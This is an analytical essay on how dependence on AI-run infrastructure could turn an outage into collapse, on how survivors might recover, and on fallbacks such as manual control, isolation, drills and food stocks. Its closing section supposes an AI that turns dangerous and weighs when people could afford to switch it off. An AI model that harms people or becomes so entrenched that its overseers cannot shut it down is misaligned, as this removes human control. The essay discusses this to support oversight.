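City dwellers today are far more exposed to a sudden failure than the people of Angkor were. *Provisioning an Early City* describes household vegetable gardens in Angkor's temple districts and more than 1,000 square kilometres of rice fields within the wider city. The region had about 4,000 square metres of land per person, while New York has about 90, including streets and roofs. Growing enough wheat for one person takes around 700 square metres even at modern American yields, so New Yorkers could not feed themselves from their own land, however well they organised.

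People also had more time to respond to a failed canal than they do to a failed pump. If a canal at Angkor silted up, the next rice harvest might be poor, but rain still fell and households could draw water from ponds. A town whose electric pumps stop may have only a day's supply of water in its tanks.

Most people in ancient states knew how to farm, so they could leave a failing state and start again elsewhere. Some were probably better off without the taxes and forced labour. Kemp makes this point, but expects a modern collapse to be much worse because so many people now depend on a global system and lack the skills to live without it. Emigrants today also need another country to admit them, as Cubans have found.

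Modern states can draw on help that the Khmer did not have. The world's food reserves would last for months, and ships can bring grain from another continent after a bad harvest. Tainter argued in 1988 that a modern state can hardly collapse alone, because a neighbour or an international lender will take it over or prop it up. He also concluded that if collapse came again, it would come to the whole world at once. *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained* describes Angkor and similar cases as local collapses, in which neighbouring societies took over much of what remained, so they are a poor guide to a worldwide collapse.

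Science is probably the greatest advantage modern societies have over earlier ones. Drawing on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources, Brander and Taylor conclude that people are most likely to change their ways if they agree on a correct explanation of the problem. They suggest that farmers who blame exhausted soil on a lack of rain may respond with more rain dances. Engineers today can measure salt in a field or silt in a canal long before either becomes a disaster. They find it harder to explain why a learned model made a bad decision, and a utility that can't find the cause of a failure may waste weeks on the wrong repair.

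## Could a collapsed society recover?

If a worldwide collapse left millions of people alive, their descendants would probably rebuild an industrial society, though it might take them centuries. Nobody can test this, because all known collapses have been local. The case for recovery therefore rests on rough calculations about survivors, growth and fuel, and on how much people would still know.

### Three outcomes

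A society can recover from a terrible disaster within a few years, as Puerto Rico did from its eleven-month blackout. It can also stay collapsed for generations. After the palaces of Greece burned around 1200 BC, the Greeks stopped writing for about 400 years, apparently because only palace scribes had known how. In a permanent collapse, people would survive but never regain the ability to run a complex society.

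It is harder to show that a collapse would be permanent than to show that shortages, conflict or the collapse itself would happen. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts permanent collapse has to explain why every realistic route to recovery would stay closed. Showing that society would not recover by some date is not enough. Suppose a collapsed society has a 0.1% chance of recovering in any given year. After a century, it would still have about a 90% chance of being in ruins, and an observer might well conclude that it would never recover. After 5,000 years, that chance would be below 1%. A society with sewers, schools and railways but no smartphones might also count as having recovered, since recovery doesn't require today's institutions or technology.

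Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that judging safety measures by how often people recover from catastrophes can mislead. Suppose that 1,000 possible futures include 100 catastrophes, ten of them permanent. A new safety measure prevents 60 of the recoverable ones and two of the permanent ones. The share of catastrophes that are permanent rises from 10% to 21%, but the world is safer because the number of permanent catastrophes falls from ten to eight.

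### How many survivors would be enough?

In 2020 the researcher Luisa Rodriguez estimated how likely a collapse of civilisation would be to cause human extinction within about a generation. She defined collapse as nearly all the world's critical systems, including power, water, industrial farming and government, failing at the same time for more than six months.

| Share of people killed at the start | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's view of extinction |
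|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure and a severe change in climate | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure and a temporary change in climate | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls below a threshold somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000. In principle, humanity could regrow from far fewer. She puts the genetic minimum at 100 to 1,000 people, and notes that some ten million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

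Her main argument is that survivors would be scattered, so one drought or epidemic could not kill them all. Eight million survivors could form 800 groups of 10,000. If each group had a 99% chance of dying out, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would die out is 0.99 to the power of 800, or about 1 in 3,000.

As Rodriguez acknowledges, that result depends heavily on each group's survival being independent of the others'. If there were also a 5% chance of something killing every group, such as a new pandemic carried by refugees, the risk of extinction would be at least 5%, however many groups there were.

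Survivors would also have shops, warehouses, tools and libraries to draw on while they learned to farm. Rodriguez calls this time the grace period, a term from *The Knowledge*, the scientist Lewis Dartnell's guide to rebuilding civilisation. The grace period gets longer as more people die. Food reserves that would last eight billion people for four to seven months would last 800 million people for three to six years, if none of the food spoiled.

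Many survivors would already know how to produce their own food. Rodriguez estimates that between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers, and that more than 50 million would still have the skills, land and tools to feed themselves. City dwellers would have more to learn. The Franklin expedition, more than 100 well-equipped explorers, died in the Arctic because they lacked the local Inuit's knowledge of how to live there. Rodriguez looked up the skills that several such expeditions had lacked and found nearly all of them in a popular survival handbook, though someone who has read how to hunt a seal may still be unable to catch one.

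She expects survivors to fight over supplies until there are few enough people for the supplies to last. Even if half the world had already died, she thinks fighting and hunger might reduce the remaining four billion to between 10 million and 100 million. This may be too pessimistic, because in Moersdorf and colleagues' crop model, farms without fuel, fertiliser or pesticides still produce more than half of today's harvest. If only a quarter of that food reached people, it could feed about two billion of them.

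Rodriguez may be too hopeful about how the fighting would end. She argues that it would be irrational to go on fighting once there was enough for everyone, but a security dilemma could keep frightened people fighting even then. She spent only one to two hours on conflict and five to ten on survival without critical systems, so her work is best read as a first step, which is how she describes it.

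The failure of AI-managed infrastructure would most resemble Rodriguez's mildest case, because it would leave most roads, seeds and tools intact. It would also kill few people on the first day, so eight billion people would need food from the same stores, but they could also make repairs. Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere even if half of humanity died, and most of the experts she consulted agreed. She argues that the four billion survivors could keep critical systems running in at least some places.

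### How often do disasters get that large?

Disasters that leave only a few thousand people alive may be so rare that they hardly matter. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (Hanson, 2007), which appeared as a book chapter in 2008, the economist Robin Hanson tries to estimate how rare. For many kinds of disaster, the chance that an event in a given period has a severity S greater than some size s roughly follows a power law:

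P(S > s) = ks^(−α)

Here k sets how common the disasters are overall, and the exponent α sets how quickly they become rarer as they get bigger. If α is 1, a disaster at least twice as large is half as likely, so small and large disasters do equal harm in the long run. If α is above 1, small disasters do most of the harm, and if it is below 1, a few enormous ones do.

Hanson collected from published studies the exponents for deaths. The last two columns of the table follow from the formula. The final column compares neighbouring size bands, such as disasters that kill 10,000 to 100,000 people with those that kill 1,000 to 10,000.

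| Disaster | α | How much rarer events ten times as deadly are | Total deaths in a size band, compared with the band below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes, terrorist attacks | 1.4 | 25 times | 0.4 times as many |
| Floods | 1.35 | 22 times | 0.45 times as many |
| Hurricanes | 0.58 | 3.8 times | 2.6 times as many |
| Earthquakes, wars | 0.41 | 2.6 times | 3.9 times as many |
| Whooping cough, measles | 0.26 | 1.8 times | 5.5 times as many |

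If the law holds for the largest events, most expected deaths from war come from wars that would kill a large part of humanity, even though no war has yet done so. Hanson concludes that people willing to spend money to prevent small wars should spend far more to prevent enormous ones.

Hanson also looks for signs of social collapse in these numbers. The exponent for the energy of earthquakes is about 1, while for deaths it is 0.41. For both to be true, deaths would have to rise roughly as energy to the power of 2.4, so an earthquake with ten times the energy would kill about 275 times as many people. Hanson suggests that a large shock may do extra damage by breaking down cooperation. For example, a judge whose life is at stake may take a bribe. Thieves then expect to go free, so people stop investing in anything a thief could take. He admits that the numbers do not prove this. Deaths might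 instead vary much more than energy because some earthquakes happen to strike cities.

The power law can't continue indefinitely, because no disaster can kill more people than there are. Hanson considers two ways in which it might end. Let T be the total population and D the number who die. With a hard cutoff, D equals S until S reaches T, and then everyone is dead. With a soft cutoff,

1/D = 1/S + 1/T

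In a world of eight billion people, an event of severity eight billion would kill everyone under the hard cutoff but only half under the soft one. Under the soft cutoff, an event would have to be about 80 million times more severe than that to leave fewer than 100 people alive. The hard cutoff suits a disaster that people can do little to resist, while the soft one suits a disaster in which distance, wealth or health protects some people much better than others.

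Using the exponent for wars and the hard cutoff, Hanson gets a yearly chance of about 1 in 1,000 that a disaster kills everyone. With the soft cutoff, the yearly chance that a disaster leaves fewer than 100 people alive is about 1 in 500,000. The choice of cutoff changes the answer 500-fold, and no data can show which cutoff is right, because no recorded disaster has killed most of humanity.

The exponent is uncertain too. Using wars that kill a million people to estimate the frequency of wars that kill four billion means extrapolating 4,000-fold. The larger wars are 30 times rarer with an exponent of 0.41, but about 145 times rarer with 0.6. Hanson notes that a lognormal distribution, under which very large events are usually much rarer, may fit some of the data better. He treats the power law as a reference case and calls his analysis "very crude and initial". For AI outages, researchers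 have no record of large events from which to estimate an exponent, and the systems are changing so fast that an estimate from this decade might be wrong in the next.

### How fast could survivors regrow?

Surviving is much easier than rebuilding, and Rodriguez deliberately left out the possibility that survivors would never regain advanced technology. Hanson assumes that 100 people living close together could start again as hunter-gatherers. He estimates that once their descendants were growing as fast as early farmers did, they would reach today's population and productivity within 20,000 years.

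Early farmers doubled their numbers about every thousand years. At that rate, ten million survivors would take about 9,600 years to become eight billion. But Hanson himself attributes early farmers' slow growth to the need to domesticate new plants and animals before settling new land. Survivors would already have wheat, potatoes and cattle. If their population grew by 1% a year, as it did in many farming countries in the nineteenth century, they would need about 670 years. Europe lost perhaps a third to a half of its people to the Black Death after 1347 and took about two centuries to replace them.

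Damaged soil would probably not prevent recovery. The world has about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland, or 0.2 hectares per person. If a tenth of the population survived, each survivor would have two hectares, and they could leave the worst land unfarmed. They would still need to live near the good land, and some irrigated areas would be useless without pumps.

The number of survivors also matters because industry needs specialists. A town of 5,000 might support a blacksmith and a doctor, but not a ball bearing factory. Hanson argues that for a group of 100, most modern machines and books would be nearly useless, since the machines would soon break and the books would describe work that nobody had the time or materials to do. Rodriguez puts much more trust in leftover tools and libraries. Both could be right, because Rodriguez is mostly thinking of millions of survivors and Hanson of a hundred.

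### Is there enough fuel for a second industrial revolution?

Britain industrialised by burning coal that lay close to the surface, and much of that coal is gone. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025), a review of how the connections within global society create danger, describes how this could keep a collapsed society from industrialising again. Easily reached fuel once helped people build machines that gave them more energy, and without it that process might not restart.

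In a 2015 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, Dartnell pointed out that smelting metal and making glass, concrete and fertiliser take great heat, most of which comes from fossil fuels. His answer to whether a society could industrialise without them is "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult", according to the Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*. *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* reproduces a passage of the essay explaining that mirrors can concentrate enough sunlight to drive a generator but struggle to reach the temperature of a blast furnace. Dartnell told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that survivors would have to rebuild along a different path from the one societies took the first time.

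There is still a lot of coal, however. Companies could mine about a trillion tonnes with today's methods, enough to last more than a century at the current rate of nearly nine billion tonnes a year. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2015 that companies could profitably mine about 23 billion tonnes in the Powder River Basin of Wyoming and Montana. That is about ten times as much as Britain mined between 1700 and 1850. The coal lies in thick seams, but mining companies use enormous machines to strip away the rock and soil above them. Survivors with shovels would get far less of it, though they could start with the seams that existing pits have exposed.

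The fuel argument is therefore stronger for a collapse in the distant future than for one in the next few decades. The philosopher William MacAskill (2022) considers a world that has "used up all fossil fuels", and cites with regret Dartnell's conclusion that rebuilding without them would be very difficult. The world may never burn all its coal, because solar and wind power have become cheap. Oil is scarcer near the surface, but Britain had factories and railways decades before the first modern American oil well was drilled in 1859.

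Survivors would have a great advantage over the first industrialists because they could use scrap metal. Arnscheidt and colleagues point out that people could take it from ruined cities. A rich country has roughly ten tonnes of iron and steel in use per person, so one with 60 million people has about 600 million tonnes. Britain smelted about 2.3 million tonnes of iron in 1850, so the scrap would equal more than 250 years of that output, although some of it would rust. A blacksmith can also reshape a steel beam with much less fuel than it takes to smelt the same amount of metal from ore.

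People could smelt new iron with charcoal, which they would make by heating wood with little air. *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?* (Lall, 2015) cites Dartnell's example of Brazil, where companies still smelt iron this way. An efficient charcoal furnace needs about 2.6 tonnes of dry wood for each tonne of iron, and a good eucalyptus plantation grows about 15 tonnes of wood per hectare each year. At those rates, matching Britain's output in 1850 would take about 4,000 square kilometres of plantation, or 2% of the area of Great Britain. An eighteenth-century furnace needed perhaps ten tonnes of wood per tonne of iron, and an ordinary European woodland grows about four tonnes per hectare each year. With that furnace and woodland, the same output would take 57,500 square kilometres, more than a quarter of the island. Going by these rough figures, knowing how to build a good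 furnace could matter more than having coal.

Charcoal could not replace coal at today's scale. Even at the Brazilian rates, making as much iron as the world does now would take a plantation larger than Saudi Arabia. But a society a tenth or a hundredth the size of ours would need much less iron and could get most of it from scrap.

Hydroelectric dams need no fuel, and they now generate about as much electricity as the world produced from all sources in the late 1960s. Turbines wear out, but survivors who kept even a few running could melt scrap in electric furnaces and make fertiliser. Norsk Hydro began in 1905 by using Norwegian waterfalls to power electric arcs that turned air into fertiliser, an inefficient process that needed no coal.

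Hanson doubts that used-up resources would hinder recovery much, because countries' growth rates today don't seem to depend on their natural resources. This is weak evidence, since Japan can import coal and a collapsed world could not. Still, the loss of easy fuel seems more likely to slow recovery than prevent it. To meet Sienicki and Sienicki's test, someone would have to explain why scrap, wood, rivers and the remaining coal would never be enough for recovery anywhere.

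### Dependence as a latent risk

Losing knowledge might hinder recovery more than losing fuel. Arnscheidt and colleagues use the term "latent risk" for a danger that does no harm until circumstances change. Their example is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. It might work well for decades, but the planet would heat up very quickly if the spraying stopped.

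They argue that the damage from a disaster depends on how vulnerable a society is and how much its reactions amplify the initial shock. They think the world is becoming more vulnerable because countries are more closely connected and rely on fewer kinds of crops and suppliers, and because most people now need advanced technology to stay alive. They borrow an image of 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one much less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all will. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they warn that losing simpler methods can make such changes hard to reverse.

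The review is a framework and does not measure any of these effects. The effects of its three trends are also mixed, since trade has made local famines easier to relieve. It warns more specifically that survivors may need a much larger group to cooperate effectively than to stay genetically healthy, so the minimum could be well above Rodriguez's 100 to 1,000. A weakened population would also be less able to survive another disaster. *What could go wrong?*, a survey of lists of catastrophes, reports a similar conclusion by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the review. He thinks extinction is difficult to bring about because some people nearly always survive somewhere, but he worries that failures of power and food supply would leave them vulnerable to the next disaster.

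A collapsed society could lose knowledge stored only on computers if it had no working machines to read it. In 1986 the BBC published a survey of British life on special laser discs to mark 900 years since the Domesday Book, which anyone who knows medieval Latin can still read. By about 2000 hardly any working machines could read the discs, and specialists had to rescue the contents.

### If only the models know how

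Dependence on AI could make this problem worse, because a trained AI model is harder to use without a computer than other records are. People could still read a digital manual if someone had printed it, but a printed model would be billions of numbers with no explanation. To produce one word, a language model with 100 billion of these numbers does about 200 billion additions and multiplications. A person doing one every ten seconds would need about 63,000 years to produce that word.

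Smaller language models, however, can run on an ordinary laptop instead of in a data centre. A village with a laptop and a solar panel could use one to find out how to purify water or build a charcoal furnace. The model would make mistakes, some dangerous, but the villagers could learn more from it than from most of their books. They would learn much less from a model trained to run a city's pumps, because it only turns sensor readings into commands.

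People could often work out the missing knowledge from the equipment. If a city lost the AI model that ran its water supply, the pumps, pipes and valves would still be there. An engineer could open a valve, measure the pressure and write down what happened, and after some months would have a crude set of rules. The city would get less water than it did under the model, and some pipes might burst. This would be much harder in a chemical plant, where a wrong guess can cause an explosion, or in a plant that the model had designed and nobody had ever understood.

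Computer chips are the most worrying case. Making advanced ones takes thousands of specialised suppliers, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the most advanced machines that print the circuits. If engineers came to rely on AI to design chips and run the factories, survivors might need working chips to recover the knowledge of how to make more. They would have perhaps a few decades before most of the existing chips failed. After that, they could lose any knowledge stored only in the AI models, perhaps permanently.

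They could have an industrial society without those chips, though. Engineers ran waterworks, railways and national power grids before anyone had built an electronic computer. Survivors who lost every chip would be trying to reach the technology of the 1930s, and they would have ruined examples of it around them.

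## What would stop an outage from becoming a collapse?

The most useful protection is probably to keep essential services able to run without AI and to store enough fuel at waterworks to pump water while crews repair everything else. Both cost little compared with the damage a long outage would do. Measures for the later stages of a collapse, such as rationing plans and hand ploughs, are also worth having, but there is less evidence that they would work. Governments require few of these measures, though they recommend many.

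### Running without the AI

Pendleton and colleagues want governments and companies to apply to AI the practices engineers already use when adding other risky technologies to critical systems. They argue mainly that this has to happen now, while companies are still installing AI, because reversing course later could be prohibitively expensive. They also think the current boom gives companies enough incentive to accept the extra cost. A water company that is refitting 60 pumping stations can have an electrician add a manual switch to each one while the control cabinet is open. If it waits ten years, it has to send somebody back to all 60, and it may no longer employ anyone who can run the pumps by hand.

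CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to make sure that any process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control, and to decide beforehand how badly the AI must perform before they switch. They say emergency plans should cover how to bypass or replace the AI. They recommend limiting how far AI controls equipment without a person involved, and say language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. They also suggest that buyers ask suppliers whether a product works without the internet and whether operators can turn off its AI features.

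The point at which a learned controller should hand over depends on how fast its replacement can act. For a water tank, the rule is

handover level = lowest safe level + (fastest fall × time the replacement needs)

Suppose an AI controls the pumps that fill a tank five metres deep. The water must never drop below two metres, and its level can fall by at most 0.6 metres an hour. If a simple fixed-rule controller can bring the pumps to full power in half an hour, the AI must hand over control at 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 2.3 metres. If the only replacement is a worker two hours' drive away, it must hand over at 3.2 metres. The AI can therefore use 2.7 metres of the tank with the controller as backup, but only 1.8 with the worker. A larger range lets it do more of its pumping at night, when electricity is cheap, so a good fallback also makes the AI more useful. The computer scientist Lui Sha described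 this kind of design in 2001, in which a simple controller that engineers can verify is ready to take over from a more complex one. The design fails if both controllers rely on the same broken sensor, so a careful operator would install a second sensor of a different type.

### Cutting the outside connections

The most ambitious official programme has little to do with AI. In *CI Fortify* (2025), Australia's cybersecurity agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, asks operators to identify the few systems that a vital service needs and the places where they could cut those systems off from every other network. Its American counterpart, CISA, published its own version in May 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the American agency asks operators to prepare to run in isolation "for weeks to months", because officials fear that China might sabotage infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan.

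A waterworks that can run for a month with its outside connections cut can also run that long without an AI model in a distant data centre.

More detailed advice followed in July from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and its foreign partners. It includes a plan for an imaginary electricity company, which cuts itself off in five steps as a threat grows:

1. People working from home lose access to the control systems.
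2. Staff on the premises lose remote access too.
3. The company disconnects the control systems from its office network.
4. It cuts the less important links between its own control systems and those of other operators.
5. It isolates the vital systems completely.

The agencies recommend testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only some may miss a dependency. For example, a pump controller might pass when tested alone because it still gets the time from another system that would be cut off in a real emergency.

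Isolating a system takes time and money. Isolated systems also miss security updates, and staff who carry data to them on memory sticks may introduce a virus. Complete isolation isn't practical for an operator whose sites are spread across a region and connected by a telephone company's lines.

The programme is also voluntary. CISA has started trial assessments of a few operators, but the regional offices that should do much of this work have lost many staff. The agency has permission to hire 329 people, and its acting director told reporters that the regional teams were a high priority. But Alger reports in *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* that the agency is rolling back services that support critical infrastructure. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* encourages American water companies to test isolation plans and keep a paper copy. This is good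 advice, but a small utility may have nobody with time to follow it.

### Practising by hand

CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* tells operators to practise running their systems manually and to test backups regularly. The law firm Crowell & Moring stresses in *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* that this means holding exercises and drills, not only writing a plan.

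Regular drills without AI need not cost much. A control room with three shifts a day has about 90 shifts a month. If its AI cuts the electricity bill by 5% and staff work one shift a month without it, the company still saves 4.94%. It would need extra staff on that shift and someone ready to turn the AI back on if the drill went badly.

Some organisations already prepare to work without systems they normally rely on. American grid rules require tests of black-start generators at least every three years. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. The evidence that drills work is mostly indirect, though. Manual operation succeeded in Ukraine and at Norsk Hydro, but neither case shows how much practice a crew needs or how soon it forgets.

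### Updates and second suppliers

An operator can limit the damage from a bad update by installing it on a few machines first. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty July 2024 update to 1% of the affected computers and waited an hour, it would have crashed about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million. The company has since adopted staged releases. Engineers can also run a new version of a learned controller on live data for some weeks without letting it send commands, and compare its decisions with the old version's.

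Staging delays updates, which is a serious drawback when attackers already know about the flaw that an update fixes. It can also miss faults that appear only under unusual conditions, as it did at Microsoft in 2026.

Buying a backup from a different supplier protects against a flaw in one product, but less than one might expect. In an experiment John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, students independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. In a million tests, several versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been unrelated, because people find the same parts of a problem difficult. Elliot Kim and colleagues found a similar weakness in language models in 2025. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

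Using two different designs also requires two sets of spare parts, two training courses and a connection between the designs. That connection may fail, as L3Harris says happened in the air traffic network. So for most utilities, the best backup for a learned model is probably a set of fixed rules rather than a second learned model. Fixed rules are less efficient, but they are cheap, engineers can check them, and they are unlikely to share the model's mistakes.

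### Fuel for the pumps

If the automation can't be replaced in time, water is the first supply to protect. Treating and pumping a cubic metre takes roughly half a kilowatt-hour of electricity. A town of 50,000 people who each use 300 litres a day therefore needs about 7,500 kilowatt-hours a day, which a diesel generator can produce from about 2,000 litres of fuel. One 30,000-litre tanker of diesel would keep the town supplied with water for 15 days. Bringing in water by road instead would take 25 tankers of that size a day, or 375 over the same period, even at the relief agencies' minimum of 15 litres per person a day.

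A suitable generator might cost $300,000, or $6 per resident in a town of 50,000. Somebody has to test it every month and replace the diesel before it goes stale. After the 2021 freeze, Texas passed a law that makes water utilities plan how to maintain pressure during power cuts of more than a day. But many of the water systems that failed in that storm were already subject to rules on emergency power, so regulators also need to check that the generators start.

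Operators should store fuel on site. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that they will compete for fuel, chemicals and repair crews in a crisis. For example, ten waterworks may have contracts with the same fuel company, which may only have enough lorries to supply two.

### Grain, medicine and the kitchen cupboard

Switzerland requires importers to keep stocks of basic foods that would last the country about three to four months. The companies sell and replace the stocks in their normal business, so little goes to waste, and the scheme costs each resident a little over ten francs a year. Finland makes drug companies and importers hold between three and ten months' supply of many essential medicines, far more than the two weeks that German wholesalers must keep. The United States has a national stockpile of medical supplies but no large government grain reserve, and relies on whatever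 grain farmers and traders have in store.

Official advice to households is more modest:

| Place | What the government advises |
|---|---|
| European Union | At least 72 hours of supplies |
| Germany | Ideally ten days |
| Sweden | One week |
| Britain | Three days of water, long-lasting food and cash |
| United States | Several days of food and water |

The EU's figure comes from its March 2025 strategy, which drew partly on German and Nordic plans, according to The Irish Times' *Stockpile 72 hours of supplies in case of disaster or attack* (2025). It is a recommendation to governments, several of which already had their own guidelines, according to Euronews (2025). The European Commission also plans a stockpiling strategy and minimum preparedness requirements, according to its *Preparedness*. In May 2026, a panel of 150 randomly chosen citizens gave the Commission 20 more recommendations,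 according to *Commission receives 20 citizens' recommendations to strengthen emergency preparedness in the EU* (2026). Britain's advice dates from the "Be Ready" campaign of October 2026, which Lichtenberg describes.

Three days of supplies would have covered the Iberian blackout but not the longest power cuts in Texas. The main benefit of household supplies may be to other people. If half of a city's households can look after themselves for three days, the first water tankers can go to people who could not afford to prepare or who need extra water because they are ill.

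Governments should also be careful how they give this advice. If every household bought three extra days of food in one week, shops would have to sell 43% more than usual. If households spread those purchases over ten weeks, the increase would be about 4%. Britain's announcement helped to start a buying rush in America, where nobody had asked people to stock up. PreparEU (2025), a two-year European project that surveyed countries on how they inform the public about risks, argues for more coordination at EU level. That might at least prevent one government from recommending three days of supplies and its neighbour ten, with no explanation of the difference.

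### Keeping people from fighting

A government can prepare for rationing while its computers still work. In the 1970s the United States printed nearly five billion petrol coupons, stored them in case of an oil shortage, and destroyed them unused a decade later. Officials also need to know whom to give coupons to. A town hall could print its list of residents once a year and lock it in a cupboard. This would cost almost nothing, though some people would have moved since the last printing and the list would need protection from thieves. Wartime Britain is good evidence that people accept rationing when they think it is fair, but Britain still had working telephones, trains and courts.

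People also need information they believe. Switzerland has designated meeting points where residents can go for news and help if telephones and power fail. An official there can say when the shops will open, which nobody told the people of Concepción in 2010, and can contradict a rumour about an approaching mob. But residents will believe the official only if earlier announcements were true, so it is better to say "we don't know yet" than to make a confident guess that turns out wrong.

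None of this works without local officials, who need to be paid. The Payne Institute's *Managing the AI Future* argues that institutions applying AI rules can look well governed on paper while depending on administrative staff and infrastructure that are often the first to weaken under stress. A ration plan has the same weakness. In 2025 Sweden's central bank agreed with banks and card companies on a target of July 2026 for letting people buy food, medicine and fuel by card when data connections are down. That would help police officers buy food, but a city that can't run its payroll would also need cash and a paper list of its employees.

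### Food without industry, and food without farms

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research group that David Denkenberger co-founded, plans for shortages that would outlast any of these stocks. To estimate crop losses in the first year after a worldwide loss of electricity, Moersdorf and colleagues assume that governments ration fuel, fertiliser and pesticide.

One of the group's ideas is to run engines on wood gas once the diesel is gone. Wood heated in a closed stove with too little air to burn fully gives off carbon monoxide and hydrogen, which an ordinary petrol engine can burn after some modification. Europeans drove hundreds of thousands of vehicles this way during the Second World War, and the US government published building instructions in 1989. The process is slow and dirty, and carbon monoxide is poisonous.

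Farmers could also plough with cattle. A pair of trained oxen ploughs about 0.4 hectares a day, or 16 hectares in a 40-day season. The United States could feed itself from roughly a third of the land it now uses for maize, wheat and soybeans, even with the later-year losses, and ploughing that third would take about 1.75 million pairs. Richards counts 92 million cattle in the country, which is plenty, but there are hardly any ox ploughs and few people know how to train an ox. A government could cheaply store plough designs and a few thousand examples for factories and blacksmiths to copy.

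In 2021 Denkenberger and colleagues estimated that spending about $30 million on preparing for the loss of industry would probably do more for the long-term future than spending it on AI safety. They based this partly on a conference poll and partly on one author's guesses, so although the plans are cheap, the estimate is weak evidence of how well they would work.

Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, considers the opposite disaster, in which every crop in the world dies at once and nothing will grow outdoors again, but American factories, power stations and roads are undamaged. The US can't trade, and in the worst case it can't fish or use dead plants either. Richards asks whether Americans could build a new food supply before the old one ran out.

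In September, just before the main harvest, food in the United States would last this long at 2,100 kilocalories per person per day:

| Source | With no waste or spoilage | With realistic waste and spoilage |
|---|---|---|
| Stored crops | 709 days | 617 days |
| Stored meat, milk and eggs | 32 days | 24 days |
| Live animals | 165 days | 44 days |
| Total | 906 days | 685 days |

In December, after the harvest, stored food would last almost 70 months. Converted breweries, ethanol plants and paper mills could add about three months by turning wood into sugar, if wood were available.

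Growing crops indoors under lamps would take almost seven times the electricity the United States generates, so Richards rejects it. The best replacement is bacteria that feed on natural gas, which companies already grow for animal feed. Feeding the whole country this way would take about 16% of its gas and 6% of its electricity, and the new factories would cost $530 billion, or around $1,600 per person. Richards thinks the country could probably build them in time, but with little room for error. People would also need other foods or supplements, because the bacteria do not provide complete nutrition. The proposed remedies are to design and test the factories in advance, improve the food and store more grain.

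The bacteria would be no help after a failure of AI-managed infrastructure, because the plants that grow them need gas, electricity and construction crews. The stocks would be more useful, because twenty-two months of food would give engineers a long time to repair a grid, provided that people were willing to eat what they now feed to pigs and could move the grain.

### Could people afford to switch it off?

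The case for a fallback is strongest if the AI itself becomes dangerous. Suppose that leaving a suspect AI on has a probability p of killing D people, while switching it off would kill C people through lost services. Counting only deaths, people should switch it off if

pD > C, or p > C/D

If the AI could kill 10 million people and a shutdown would kill 100,000, the shutdown is worthwhile only if the danger is more likely than 1%. If essential services can run without AI and a shutdown would kill only 1,000, that threshold falls to 0.01%. A government that put the danger at 0.5% would leave the AI running in the first case and turn it off in the second. Kaczynski's argument that people could never turn off the machines depends on C being enormous, and fallbacks would reduce it. (They might also make false alarms more common, since officials would need less evidence to act.)

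One objection to keeping AI out of infrastructure is that AI also prevents failures, so excluding it costs lives. Officials at the US Department of Energy say AI is helping them find weaknesses in the grid and work out how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026). The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, argues in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* that attackers now use AI to find and exploit weaknesses faster than traditional defences can respond, so infrastructure operators should have AI defences too. Its members sell such defences, but the threat is real. Pendleton and colleagues, who worry about dependence, also list safer transport and better diagnosis of disease among AI's benefits. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that its driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes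 causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same 56.7 million miles.

These benefits belong in C. If AI were preventing 20 deaths a day, a two-month shutdown would lead to about 1,200 more deaths, even if every pump and power station kept running.

A water company can let a model run its pumps every day and still keep the switches, fixed rules and monthly drills it needs to run them without the model. Using AI conflicts with keeping a fallback only where the AI is valuable because it lets a company do without its safety margin. Suppose a grid can safely deliver 800 megawatts under fixed rules and 950 under a learned controller. If the utility signs up 950 megawatts of homes and hospitals, it can't switch off the controller without cutting off some of them. It could instead sell the extra 150 megawatts only to customers who agree to lose it at short notice, such as data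 centres, though it would earn less for it.

The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* instead proposes treating uninterrupted computing as a national security priority because vital functions now depend on it. Stronger data centres would have fewer faults and be harder to attack. But they wouldn't help a society that needed to turn the AI off, and utilities might abandon their fallbacks if the added reliability convinced them that the AI would never stop. A country can sensibly invest in both, but if money is short, fallbacks are the better choice because they protect against more kinds of failure.

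Companies such as utilities and hauliers may not keep extra staff and old equipment voluntarily, because doing so gives them higher costs than competitors that don't. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this competitive pressure to make dependence on AI irreversible. A rule requiring all companies to keep such backups would remove the disadvantage, although customers would pay slightly more.
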